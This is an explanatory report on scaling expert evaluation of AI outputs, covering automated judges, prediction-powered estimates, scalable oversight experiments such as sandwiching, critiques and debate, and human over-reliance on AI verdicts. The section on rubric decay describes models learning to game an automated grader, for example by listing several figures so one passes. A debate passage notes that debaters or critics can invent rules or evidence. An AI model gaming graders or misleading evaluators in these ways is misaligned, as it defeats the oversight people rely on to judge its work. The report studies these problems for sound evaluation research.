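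## How far can a small number of expert judgements be stretched?

Adding specialists gives a developer better verdicts but not many more of them, because each verdict takes an expert's time and covers only one output. Developers can get more from that time by recording how the expert reached the verdict and building that reasoning into an automated judge, an AI model that scores outputs in place of a person. They can then use the judge on thousands of outputs that no expert will read.

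### From an expert's reasons to an automated judge

In October 2026, Goldfarb and colleagues described the usual method in detail. Their company, Forum AI, has a commercial interest in showing that it works. The method has five steps:

1. Senior practitioners, such as former intelligence directors and hospital leaders, judge the same model outputs and explain their verdicts. Interviewers ask what they noticed and what would have changed their minds.
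2. A small in-house group of experts looks for reasoning that recurs across the interviews and turns it into a rubric. Each standard has a rating scale and a space for the rater's reasons.
3. Other experts, few of whom worked on the rubric, use it to label a gold set. A senior expert settles disagreements. If people keep disagreeing about the same standard, its wording is probably ambiguous, and the group rewrites it.
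4. Engineers adjust the automated judge until it matches the gold labels about as well as experts match one another, or until it stops improving. They may no longer change the rubric, because they could then raise the agreement by redefining the labels to suit the judge.
5. The judge labels outputs that nobody used for tuning, and the engineers compare its labels with the experts'.

The last step is necessary because engineers who tune a judge on a couple of hundred examples may produce rules that work only on those examples.

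Forum AI tried the method on AI answers about the news. One judge sorts each source an answer cites into one of six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and flags government-controlled outlets. It should flag RT but not the BBC, which is publicly funded but editorially independent. Another judge decides whether an answer is politically neutral by following a flowchart that starts with the user's request. If the user asked for the case for one side, making that case counts as neutral and refusing does not.

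The table shows the results on the test outputs. Krippendorff's alpha again measures the agreement between experts. F1 is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the judge's flags that are right and *R* is the share of the cases needing a flag that the judge flagged. The figures are averages over the categories, weighted by how common each is.

| Decision | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge against the experts' final labels (F1) |
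|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled or not | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The experts reached the company's minimum alpha of 0.67 on everything except political lean. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that the judges reproduce the experts' consensus about as well as experts agree with one another, but the two columns can't establish that because they use different measures. If 10% of outlets were state-controlled, a judge that never flagged any would still have a weighted F1 of 0.85, while its alpha would be about zero. Forum AI's judge does find the state-controlled outlets, since its F1 is still 0.95 when both categories count equally. For the six types of source, equal weighting lowers F1 from 0.81 to 0.75, so the judge is weaker on some of the rarer types.

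The company also asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build a source judge from a short description of the task, without expert standards or gold labels. Agreement with the experts about which sources were bad, corrected for chance, was 0.03 for Claude Code's judge, 0.30 for Codex's and 0.79 for the judge built with experts. A short task description was therefore not enough for the agents to reproduce this panel's view of what makes a source bad. Because the agents never saw the panel's categories, the comparison doesn't show whether the finished rubric, pasted into an ordinary prompt, would have worked as well as the tuned judge.

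The tuned judge was much worse at scoring whole answers. Its overall sourcing scores correlated at only 0.37 with the experts' scores, although both came from the same formula. The agents' judges did worse, at 0.14 and 0.16. A developer would need a better judge than any of these to identify which answers are well sourced.

Even a reliable rubric can reflect the views of one panel. The researchers acknowledge that equally qualified experts might have set different standards, and that a single final label hides reasonable disagreement among experts. Each new field also needs new experts and a new rubric. The interviews alone took several hundred hours across the fields the company has covered, and that effort is worthwhile only if the judge will score many outputs.

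### Rubrics from physicians and critiques from financiers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses a separate rubric for each question instead of one set of standards for a whole field. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging a model's replies. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to ten points. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give ten points for telling the person to call an ambulance and subtract eight for suggesting they wait until morning. GPT-4.1 then checks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

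The physicians' rubrics can be reused to score every later model for only the cost of running the judge. OpenAI tested the judge by comparing its verdicts with physicians' verdicts on 34 general criteria that several physicians had agreed on. In five of seven subject areas, the judge matched physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did. The test didn't cover the thousands of criteria that were each written by one physician for a single conversation. A mistake in one of those criteria would affect every model's score.

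Critiques are quicker to collect than rubrics. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026), 411 finance professionals reviewed AI-written briefs about companies. For each request, they chose the best of three briefs and wrote what they liked about it and what would improve it. The questions took less than five minutes each time, so the 3,853 critiques took at most about 320 hours in total. Some complaints, such as that emojis don't belong in a business document, applied to nearly every brief and could be added directly to a rubric.

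The team then had a model revise the briefs, using either the written critiques or only the votes. A further 100 professionals, who didn't know which version was which, rated both kinds of revision above the briefs the first group had liked best. The two kinds did about equally well overall, though revisions based on critiques improved the financial content more and those based on votes were better at removing irrelevant material. Votes are therefore worth collecting even when experts have no time to explain them. But better briefs are only indirect evidence about the rubrics, because the test did not measure whether an automated judge using the rubrics would agree with professionals.

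### Where automated judges fall short

How closely an automated judge matches experts depends heavily on what it has to decide:

| Benchmark | Decision | Judge and experts agree | Experts agree with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| MKA | Whether work meets one factual criterion | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| GDPval | Which of two pieces of work is better | 66% | 71% |
| TASTE | Which of two research proposals is better | 60% (best model) | 77% (estimated) |

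On MKA, the judge needs little expertise because the experts put theirs into the rubric. It is given the original request, the finished work and the rubric, but not the task's input files, since it doesn't have to solve the task again. It still makes a mistake on 3.8% of criteria, or between two and three on a typical rubric of 71. Singh and colleagues found that it was more often too generous than too strict, passing 7.1% of the criteria that experts had failed and failing 2.1% of those they had passed. Sometimes it gave credit for a correct number that appeared in the work even though the model's final answer was different.

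The five-point gap between the automated judge and the experts on GDPval is larger than it looks, because chance alone would produce 56%. The judge is only ten points above that, and the experts are fifteen points above it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a test of judgement on questions that have no answer key. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each proposal was scored from 1 to 5 by four of them, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before the discussions, their preferences were almost useless as labels, because when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, researchers from the other pair agreed only 53% of the time.

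Agreement rose to 68% when the team used only revised scores that the researcher had marked as strongly confident. The 92 comparisons in the final benchmark meet that condition and also have a gap of at least two points between the scores. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the label on these comparisons 77% of the time. The models did badly even on these cases, which the experts found clearest. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. With 92 comparisons, the standard error is about five points, so even 60% is only about two standard errors above chance.

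The team found two biases that lowered the models' scores. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to the question each proposal was meant to answer, although the rubric excluded fit to the question. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

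Showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like, which may partly explain the mixed results. A judge model tuned on a small gold set can learn the same kind of shortcut.

The labels are debatable. Each researcher had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, followed by about four minutes of discussion. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark may therefore measure how well models predict experts' early impressions, and nobody yet knows which proposals would lead to useful research. But other researchers agreed with those impressions much more often than the models did.

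### Combining many automated scores with a few expert labels

A judge that makes mistakes can still help estimate a model's average quality, as long as experts check a random sample of its verdicts.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 answers and wants to know what share experts would pass. Experts label a random sample of 400 and pass 49%. The automated judge passes 55% of the same 400, so its pass rate is six points too high. It passes 54% of the other 9,600. Subtracting six points from that gives an estimate of 48%.

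This is a prediction-powered estimate. Its general form is

estimate = λF_rest + (Y_sample − λF_sample)

*Y* is the experts' average and *F* is the judge's average, on either the labelled sample or the rest. The weight λ determines how much the judge's scores count. With λ = 1, the formula gives the 48% above, and with λ = 0, it gives the experts' average alone. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a way to choose the best weight from the data. For any weight fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is badly biased, because the biases in *F_rest* and *F_sample* cancel out.

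The judge's scores are useful because they make the estimate more precise. If the experts label *n* outputs and there are many more without labels, the variance of the estimate is approximately

Var(Y − λF) / n

Now suppose that experts would pass half of the outputs and that the judge is right 80% of the time, with as many false passes as false fails. The variance of a single expert label is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. With λ = 1, the difference between the expert's verdict and the judge's is zero 80% of the time and plus or minus one the rest of the time, so its variance is 0.20. This is 20% lower, so the developer needs 20% fewer expert labels for the same precision.

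The best weight is the covariance of the two verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's. Both say "pass" on 40% of outputs, so the covariance is 0.40 − 0.25, or 0.15, and the best weight is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. The variance then falls to

0.25 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.6² × 0.25 = 0.16

which is a saving of 36%. In general, the saving with the best weight is the square of the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts', a rule that *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives for planning how many labels to buy. For balanced verdicts like these, it depends on the judge's accuracy as follows:

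| Judge's accuracy | Labels saved with λ = 1 | Labels saved with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | None: 60% more needed | 4% |
| 70% | None: 20% more needed | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 36% |
| 90% | 60% | 64% |
| 95% | 80% | 81% |

A judge as accurate as the best model on TASTE would save almost nothing. With the 80% judge and the best weight, 256 labels would be as informative as 400 without the judge. At $150 per label, that would reduce the cost from $60,000 to $38,400.

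These sums assume that the developer knows the best weight. In practice, it has to estimate the weight from the same few labels, which adds some error. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed scores, the correlation between judge and experts must be above 1/√(n − 2) for the method to still help, where n is the number of labels. With 27 labels, the threshold is 0.2, which is the correlation of a judge that gets 60% of balanced verdicts right. With 400 labels, it is only 0.05, so the problem mostly affects very small samples.

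*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared this method with a rival called DSL on four collections of short texts. On average, both came closer to the reference results than a small number of expert labels did alone. DSL did better overall but was less consistent from one collection to another. The study, like the method, treats the experts' labels as correct, so the correction removes the judge's bias but not any mistake the experts share.

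### Comparing two systems

Developers often want to know which of two models is better, and the method works for that too. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies it to translation. For each text, the paper calculates the difference between two systems' scores twice, once with scores from people and once with scores from an automated metric. The share of human labels saved is the squared correlation between those two differences, so a correlation of 0.63 saves about 40%.

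A judge's scores can be accurate in general but of little help with such a comparison. The judge may give low scores to translations of dense contracts and high scores to translations of weather reports, as experts do, but be unable to tell which of two translations of the same contract is better. The saving depends only on its ability to compare translations of the same text. A judge that consistently scores the worse translation higher is also useful, because the formula can give it a negative weight.

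But this method estimates only averages. Even a precise estimate that 98% of dosing tables are safe is not enough for a hospital to determine whether a particular table is safe.

The gold set also has to come from people. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 software directories in a test set, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Most of the reported agreement is therefore between two models, which the paper calls a real weakness. Every model in the study came from the same family, so the labelling model and the judge may well make the same mistakes. The prediction-powered estimate avoids this problem by measuring the judge's error only on outputs that experts have labelled.

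### When the judge is no better than the model

The newest models are often the ones a developer most wants to test, and there may be no stronger model to judge them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half.

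A simple case shows where the half comes from. Assume the following:

- Every answer is either right or wrong, and the developer wants to know the model's overall accuracy.
- Experts label a random sample of answers correctly.
- The model is right more than half the time, and gets a share *w* of the questions wrong.
- The judge only says "right" or "wrong", and its verdict is mistaken at least as often as the model's answer, so on a share *w* or more.

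The most useful judge that meets these conditions catches all the wrong answers and spends its whole share of mistakes on rejecting right ones. It then rejects 2*w* of the answers, and half of its rejections are mistaken. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is

(1 − 2w) / (2(1 − w))

This is always below one half and approaches one half as *w* shrinks. If the model and the judge are each wrong 10% of the time, the most the developer can save is 0.8 / 1.8, or 44%.

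Real judges also miss some wrong answers. The next table takes a judge whose verdict is mistaken 10% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong, and applies it to three models:

| Model's accuracy | Labels saved with the best weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 64% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 99% | 7% |

The limit doesn't apply to the first model, because the judge is more accurate than that model. With the 99% model, most of the judge's rejections are false alarms, and experts have to do nearly all the work. A judge therefore becomes less useful as the models it evaluates improve, even if its own accuracy stays the same. In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, the savings were smaller than the theoretical limit.

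The condition concerns the judge's accuracy on the specific task, which a rubric or answer key can raise far above what the judge could manage alone. MKA's judge gave correct verdicts on 96% of criteria in the test with experts, while the best model satisfied about 73% of the rubrics by weight. The limit of one half doesn't apply there, because the experts had already worked out the answers. Developers who want large savings on the strongest models therefore have to pay experts to prepare the check. The argument above also leaves out judges that report their confidence, which gives more information than a verdict alone.

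### Choosing which outputs the experts see

A random sample guards against bias, but experts end up labelling many outputs on which the judge is almost certainly right. The developer can do better by sampling some groups of outputs more heavily and correcting for the uneven sampling afterwards.

Suppose several models agree about 9,000 of 10,000 outputs and disagree about the other 1,000. The judge is wrong on 2% of the first group and 40% of the second, so its overall error rate is 5.8%. If experts label 100 outputs chosen at random, the estimate of that rate has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. If they instead label 72 randomly chosen outputs from the first group and 28 from the second, and the developer weights each group by its true size, the standard error falls to about 1.75 points. A random sample of all the outputs would need 178 labels for the same precision.

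The weighting is essential because hard cases are overrepresented in the sample. The judge is wrong on about 13% of those 100 outputs, more than twice its true error rate. Labelling only the contested outputs would be even worse, because nobody would find the mistakes that all the models share.

Metric Match, the method from Unell and colleagues that picks the most representative of 20 random samples, estimates how closely a judge agrees with people so that a developer can decide whether to use the judge at all. The method gives up the guarantee of being right on average in return for smaller errors in a typical case. Across 15 datasets and four measures of agreement, its errors were 18.7% smaller than those from a random sample, and it did better in about 84% of comparisons. Its advantage was smaller for deciding whether a judge was good enough to use, where it did better 65% of the time.

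Metric Match uses other models to identify a representative sample. This works if a sample that represents the judge's agreement with those models also represents its agreement with people. If the models all miss the same kind of dosing error, the method can't detect whether a sample contains too many or too few of those errors. A developer worried about such errors is safer using a random sample or having a pharmacist plant errors in the sample.

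### Why a fixed rubric weakens

Rubrics lose value over time in both training and testing, partly because models learn to meet the easier criteria. Singh and colleagues found that a panel of four earlier models already consistently met 6,396 of MKA's 14,284 criteria, or 45%. All four of the newer models they tested scored above 95% on those criteria, so nearly half of the experts' criteria no longer help to tell the best models apart.

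Training against the rubric causes a more serious problem because it rewards the model for bad answers that the judge passes by mistake. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts to meet a difficult criterion and succeeds in 200. At the error rates found on MKA, the judge passes 196 of the good attempts and 57 of the 800 bad ones, so more than a fifth of the attempts that training reinforces are bad. If the 57 have something in common, such as listing several possible figures so that one of them is right, the model can learn to do that more often. The 7.1% rate of false passes would no longer hold, because it came from models that had not trained against this judge.

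The model can also improve on everything in the rubric and get worse at what the rubric leaves out. Its briefs may score higher and higher on 70 criteria about figures and formatting while their recommendations become less sensible. Wen and colleagues measured the same effect with human judges, who mistakenly approved more answers after the model was trained.

There is less direct evidence for rubrics. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. That is one user's impression, and it doesn't establish how the model came to behave this way. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem without any training against the judge. It found that judges tuned on one generation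 of models usually had difficulty with answers from stronger, newer models, while answers from older models were easier to judge. So a gold set can go out of date just because the answers have changed.

Forum AI keeps its test questions secret and aims to replace about 35% of them over time, keeping the rest so it can compare results from different periods. Secrecy helps against outside companies that might train on the questions, but it can't protect a developer that uses its own rubric as the reward.

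That developer needs new expert labels on its current model's outputs. The prediction-powered estimate compares the judge with experts on the same sample, so it shows how far the judge has drifted. If the judge was two points too generous before training and is ten points too generous afterwards, at least eight points of the apparent improvement are false. With 400 new labels and a judge that is right about 80% of the time, the standard error of the gap between judge and experts is a little over two points, so the developer would notice an eight-point change. A change of two or three points could easily go unnoticed, and detecting it might take several thousand labels.

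## Can people without the expertise do the checking if they are given help?

A developer who needs several thousand new labels whenever its model changes could save a lot of money if cheaper evaluators agreed with experts. An AI model might help these evaluators by looking things up, pointing out faults or arguing for each side, but people who can't judge the answer may also be unable to judge the help.

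### The sandwich

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed sandwiching as a way to test such help. Cotra's main example was medical advice from GPT-3, an early large language model. It had absorbed far more about illness than most people know, but it tended to write like a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could. Its ability lay between that of laypeople and that of doctors, hence the name. An experiment has four steps:

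1. Researchers choose a task that a model can do better than one group of people but worse than another.
2. The less able group works with the model, using whatever method of help the researchers want to test. They may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written.
3. They continue until they are convinced that their results are reliable.
4. Only then do the experts score the results. If these are poor, the researchers change the method and start again.

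Experts are needed only to test whether laypeople with help can judge answers as well as they do. Suppose three doctors each judge 400 answers at $150 per judgement, which costs $180,000. If the assisted laypeople match the doctors, the developer can have laypeople check the next 100,000 answers with the same help. Paying one doctor to judge each of those answers would cost $15 million. A new model or a new kind of question may require another test.

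Cotra agreed with a commenter that no data from the experts should enter training. If doctors had helped to train the assistant, a good result might depend on their knowledge, and the method might fail in a field without experts. The assistant must also not influence the experts' verdicts. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos before and after seeing an AI's scores. A researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, so the team also used a second standard based only on the experts' initial scores.

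### Exam questions and a chatbot

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in a simplified form in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions while chatting with a model that often made mistakes, then answered another 100 alone. The questions came from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice exams. Participants got 57% right alone and 75% with the model, whose own best score was 66%.

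Other participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story of around 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. They scored 49% alone and 77% with the model's help. The model alone scored 67% at best.

Several choices in the study made the task easier than real oversight. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Bowman and colleagues also left out the best of the five participants on each task, because that person had beaten the model without help. The assisted group's combined vote had the highest possible confidence on 84 of the MMLU questions, but about 16 of those answers were wrong.

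Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that participants did worse on MMLU questions when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. This may be because they asked more about harder questions. But the researchers suggest that some of the improvement came from participants simply answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

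A rough calculation shows how far that strategy could go. Someone who scores 57% on questions with four options might know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. The model was also right 57% of the time when asked directly. If the person accepts its answer instead of guessing, they can expect to score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

This matches the participants' actual score, so they may have improved without being able to tell when the model was wrong. The strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, a little below the actual 77%. Participants may have done better because they could ask the model for a quotation and look for it in the text, but with only 100 questions the difference may be due to chance.

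### Critiques

A model can also help by listing possible faults, since confirming a fault is often easier than finding it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find faults in summaries of short stories and articles. Those who also saw up to eight critiques written by a model found about 50% more faults than those who saw none.

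To check that these faults were real, the researchers had people write misleading summaries with a flaw that was hard to detect. Evaluators found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. They took only slightly longer with critiques, mainly because they had more faults to write down.

About 70% of the faults they reported in these summaries were valid, with or without help. They reported more faults with help, so the number of valid faults per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. A developer who counts reported faults would therefore also penalise good work more often.

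The evaluators had the original text and needed no specialist knowledge to compare it with the summary. A critique of tax advice is harder to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that AI critics can invent problems, and a layperson may not recognise an invented tax rule.

### Debate

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person chooses between them. If one side invents a rule, the other has a reason to point this out.

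Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the human judges couldn't. Each question had two possible answers, and the judges scored as follows:

| Help | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 78% |
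| Two models debating | 88% |

In an earlier study, people who could read the stories got 89% of such questions right, so debate made up for nearly all of the missing text. In debates where judges could not ask questions, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 94% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters did not change accuracy.

Debate did better partly because a single adviser can leave out evidence against its answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which such omissions caused many of the judges' mistakes. But the comparison puts the single adviser at a disadvantage, because it had to defend the wrong answer half the time. If an ordinary chatbot is right 90% of the time, a person who always accepts its answers is also right 90% of the time.

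The experiment also relied on a program that checked whether each quotation came from the story. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a debater could have made up a different story in which the wrong answer was right. The judges lacked only the text, which they would have understood if allowed to read it.

The results were weaker when the judges did not know the subject. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known science and technology, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. The judges chose the true claim 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. A single adviser made no significant difference.

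The improvement is statistically significant, but the percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and for a group that size 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. Groups of judges using weighted votes did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate worked better than a single adviser when people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19. People who already held mainstream views benefited more than the sceptics, who most needed correcting.

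### When people trust the help too much

Evaluators who see an AI's verdict may accept it when they would have done better alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues studied this problem at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They used an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They tested it on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users, whose accuracy trained human fact-checkers had already judged.

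The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and evaluators recruited online judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the evaluators' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore used the AI's verdicts for the other sentences and looked for the best way to help people judge these 280.

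The next table shows how often individual evaluators were right, depending on what they saw. The last figure in the bottom row is calculated from the others.

| Help shown | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

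Showing evaluators search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but did serious harm when it was wrong, despite an on-screen warning that the verdict could be mistaken. A bonus for accuracy did not solve the problem. Showing evaluators one argument for each verdict, as in a short debate, avoided over-reliance but did not improve accuracy, perhaps because they had so much to read.

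Over-reliance also makes extra evaluators less useful. Suppose five people independently judge a sentence that the AI got wrong, each with the accuracy in the table. Their majority is right 71% of the time without help and 75% with quotations, but only 41% if they have seen the AI's verdict. Adding more evaluators would push the 41% lower.

With quotations and a majority vote, people were 84.5% accurate on the 280 sentences. This brought accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the evaluators had no help. Some of the assisted evaluators had practised in earlier rounds, so the help may not explain the whole difference. About three quarters of the remaining mistakes were in sentences that no person checked because the AI was confident in its wrong answers.

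Recchia and colleagues found a similar problem when people did their own research. Participants read long answers by GPT-4 and could check them online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, whether or not GPT-4 had also given them guidance on what to check. People can look up an unfamiliar abbreviation online, but they can also find just enough support for a wrong answer to become more convinced by it.

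In another experiment by the same team, 192 people answered difficult questions with the help of GPT-4, knowing that it was right most of the time. Reading arguments for both answers made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but did not help overall.

### How close assisted non-experts come to experts

One way to compare these experiments is to calculate how much of the gap between unassisted people and the standard the help closed:

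share closed = (assisted − unassisted) / (standard − unassisted)

The standard is 100% where the researchers treated the reference answers as correct. The shares are only rough guides because the tasks differ in difficulty and in how often a guess would be right.

| Task | What people lacked | Standard | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions with debate | The text | 89%, people who could read the text | 97% |
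| Story questions with a chatbot | Time to read | 93.5%, readers without the time limit | 63% |
| MMLU with a chatbot | Knowledge of the subject | 90%, estimate for experts | 55% |
| Science claims with debate | Knowledge of the subject | 100%, reference answers | 28% |
| Uncertain sentences with quotations | Training in fact-checking | 100%, trained fact-checkers' verdicts | 18% |

Help worked best for people who lacked only the text or the time to read it, because the model could give them the passage they needed. A commenter on Cotra's post had suggested creating non-experts this way, by giving capable people too little time or withholding relevant facts. This is convenient for experiments, but it probably makes help look more effective than it would be for someone who doesn't know tax law. The last row covers only the sentences on which the AI was least reliable, so its help was bound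 to be limited.

There is less evidence about time. A debate transcript could run to at most 900 words, about a sixth of a story's length, so it probably saved the judges some reading. But the MMLU participants averaged nearly 11 turns of conversation per question, and an expert might have answered some of those questions at once. Evaluators in the experiments with Google DeepMind's fact-checker spent about four minutes on each sentence, but Jain and colleagues give only one average for people with and without help combined.

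None of the experiments in the table gave experts the same help, so they can't show whether non-experts with help would match experts with help. Other evidence is mixed. A 2024 review of 106 experiments, summarised by Recchia and colleagues, found that when people were better than the AI, the two together usually did better than either alone. That suggests experts would benefit from help in fields where they still outperform models.

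But the Google DeepMind evaluators benefited less from help as they improved. After practice, their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations then no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. These evaluators were members of the public rather than professionals, so a doctor might respond differently. A developer would have to test the help with each group of evaluators and retest it as they gained experience.

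### Tests with known answers

Nearly all these experiments used questions with known answers, but people most need help when nobody knows the answer. Questions with agreed answers tend to be clearer than the ones professionals argue about, so a method might work on exam questions but fail on a contract dispute that no court has decided.

Researchers need reference answers to measure the accuracy of the verdicts, but those answers only have to be unknown to the participants. Researchers can plant a flaw, as in the misleading summaries, or use a legal case that a court has decided but the participants haven't heard of. They can also give experts far more time than the assisted evaluators have. Getting reliable reference answers becomes harder as models improve, and Jain and colleagues expect experts' answers to be increasingly difficult to obtain at the quality needed for a standard.

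Cotra argues that a method can be used beyond questions with known answers because, if it has worked in several fields and for people at several levels of ability, it has a good chance of working when the model becomes slightly better than the best experts. This is reasonable if the method helps people recognise good evidence, but much less convincing if it works because people know things the model doesn't, as may have happened with the MMLU questions.

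The results cover exam questions, reading comprehension, faults in summaries and short factual claims, but not long professional work such as contracts, treatment plans or research proposals. The home-office deduction question is close to the tasks in the experiments, because an assistant can quote the rule that excludes employees and a layperson can read it. A contract is less like those tasks. Another commenter on Cotra's post noted that business owners have relied on lawyers for centuries, but still expected an owner who also knows the law to get a much better contract.
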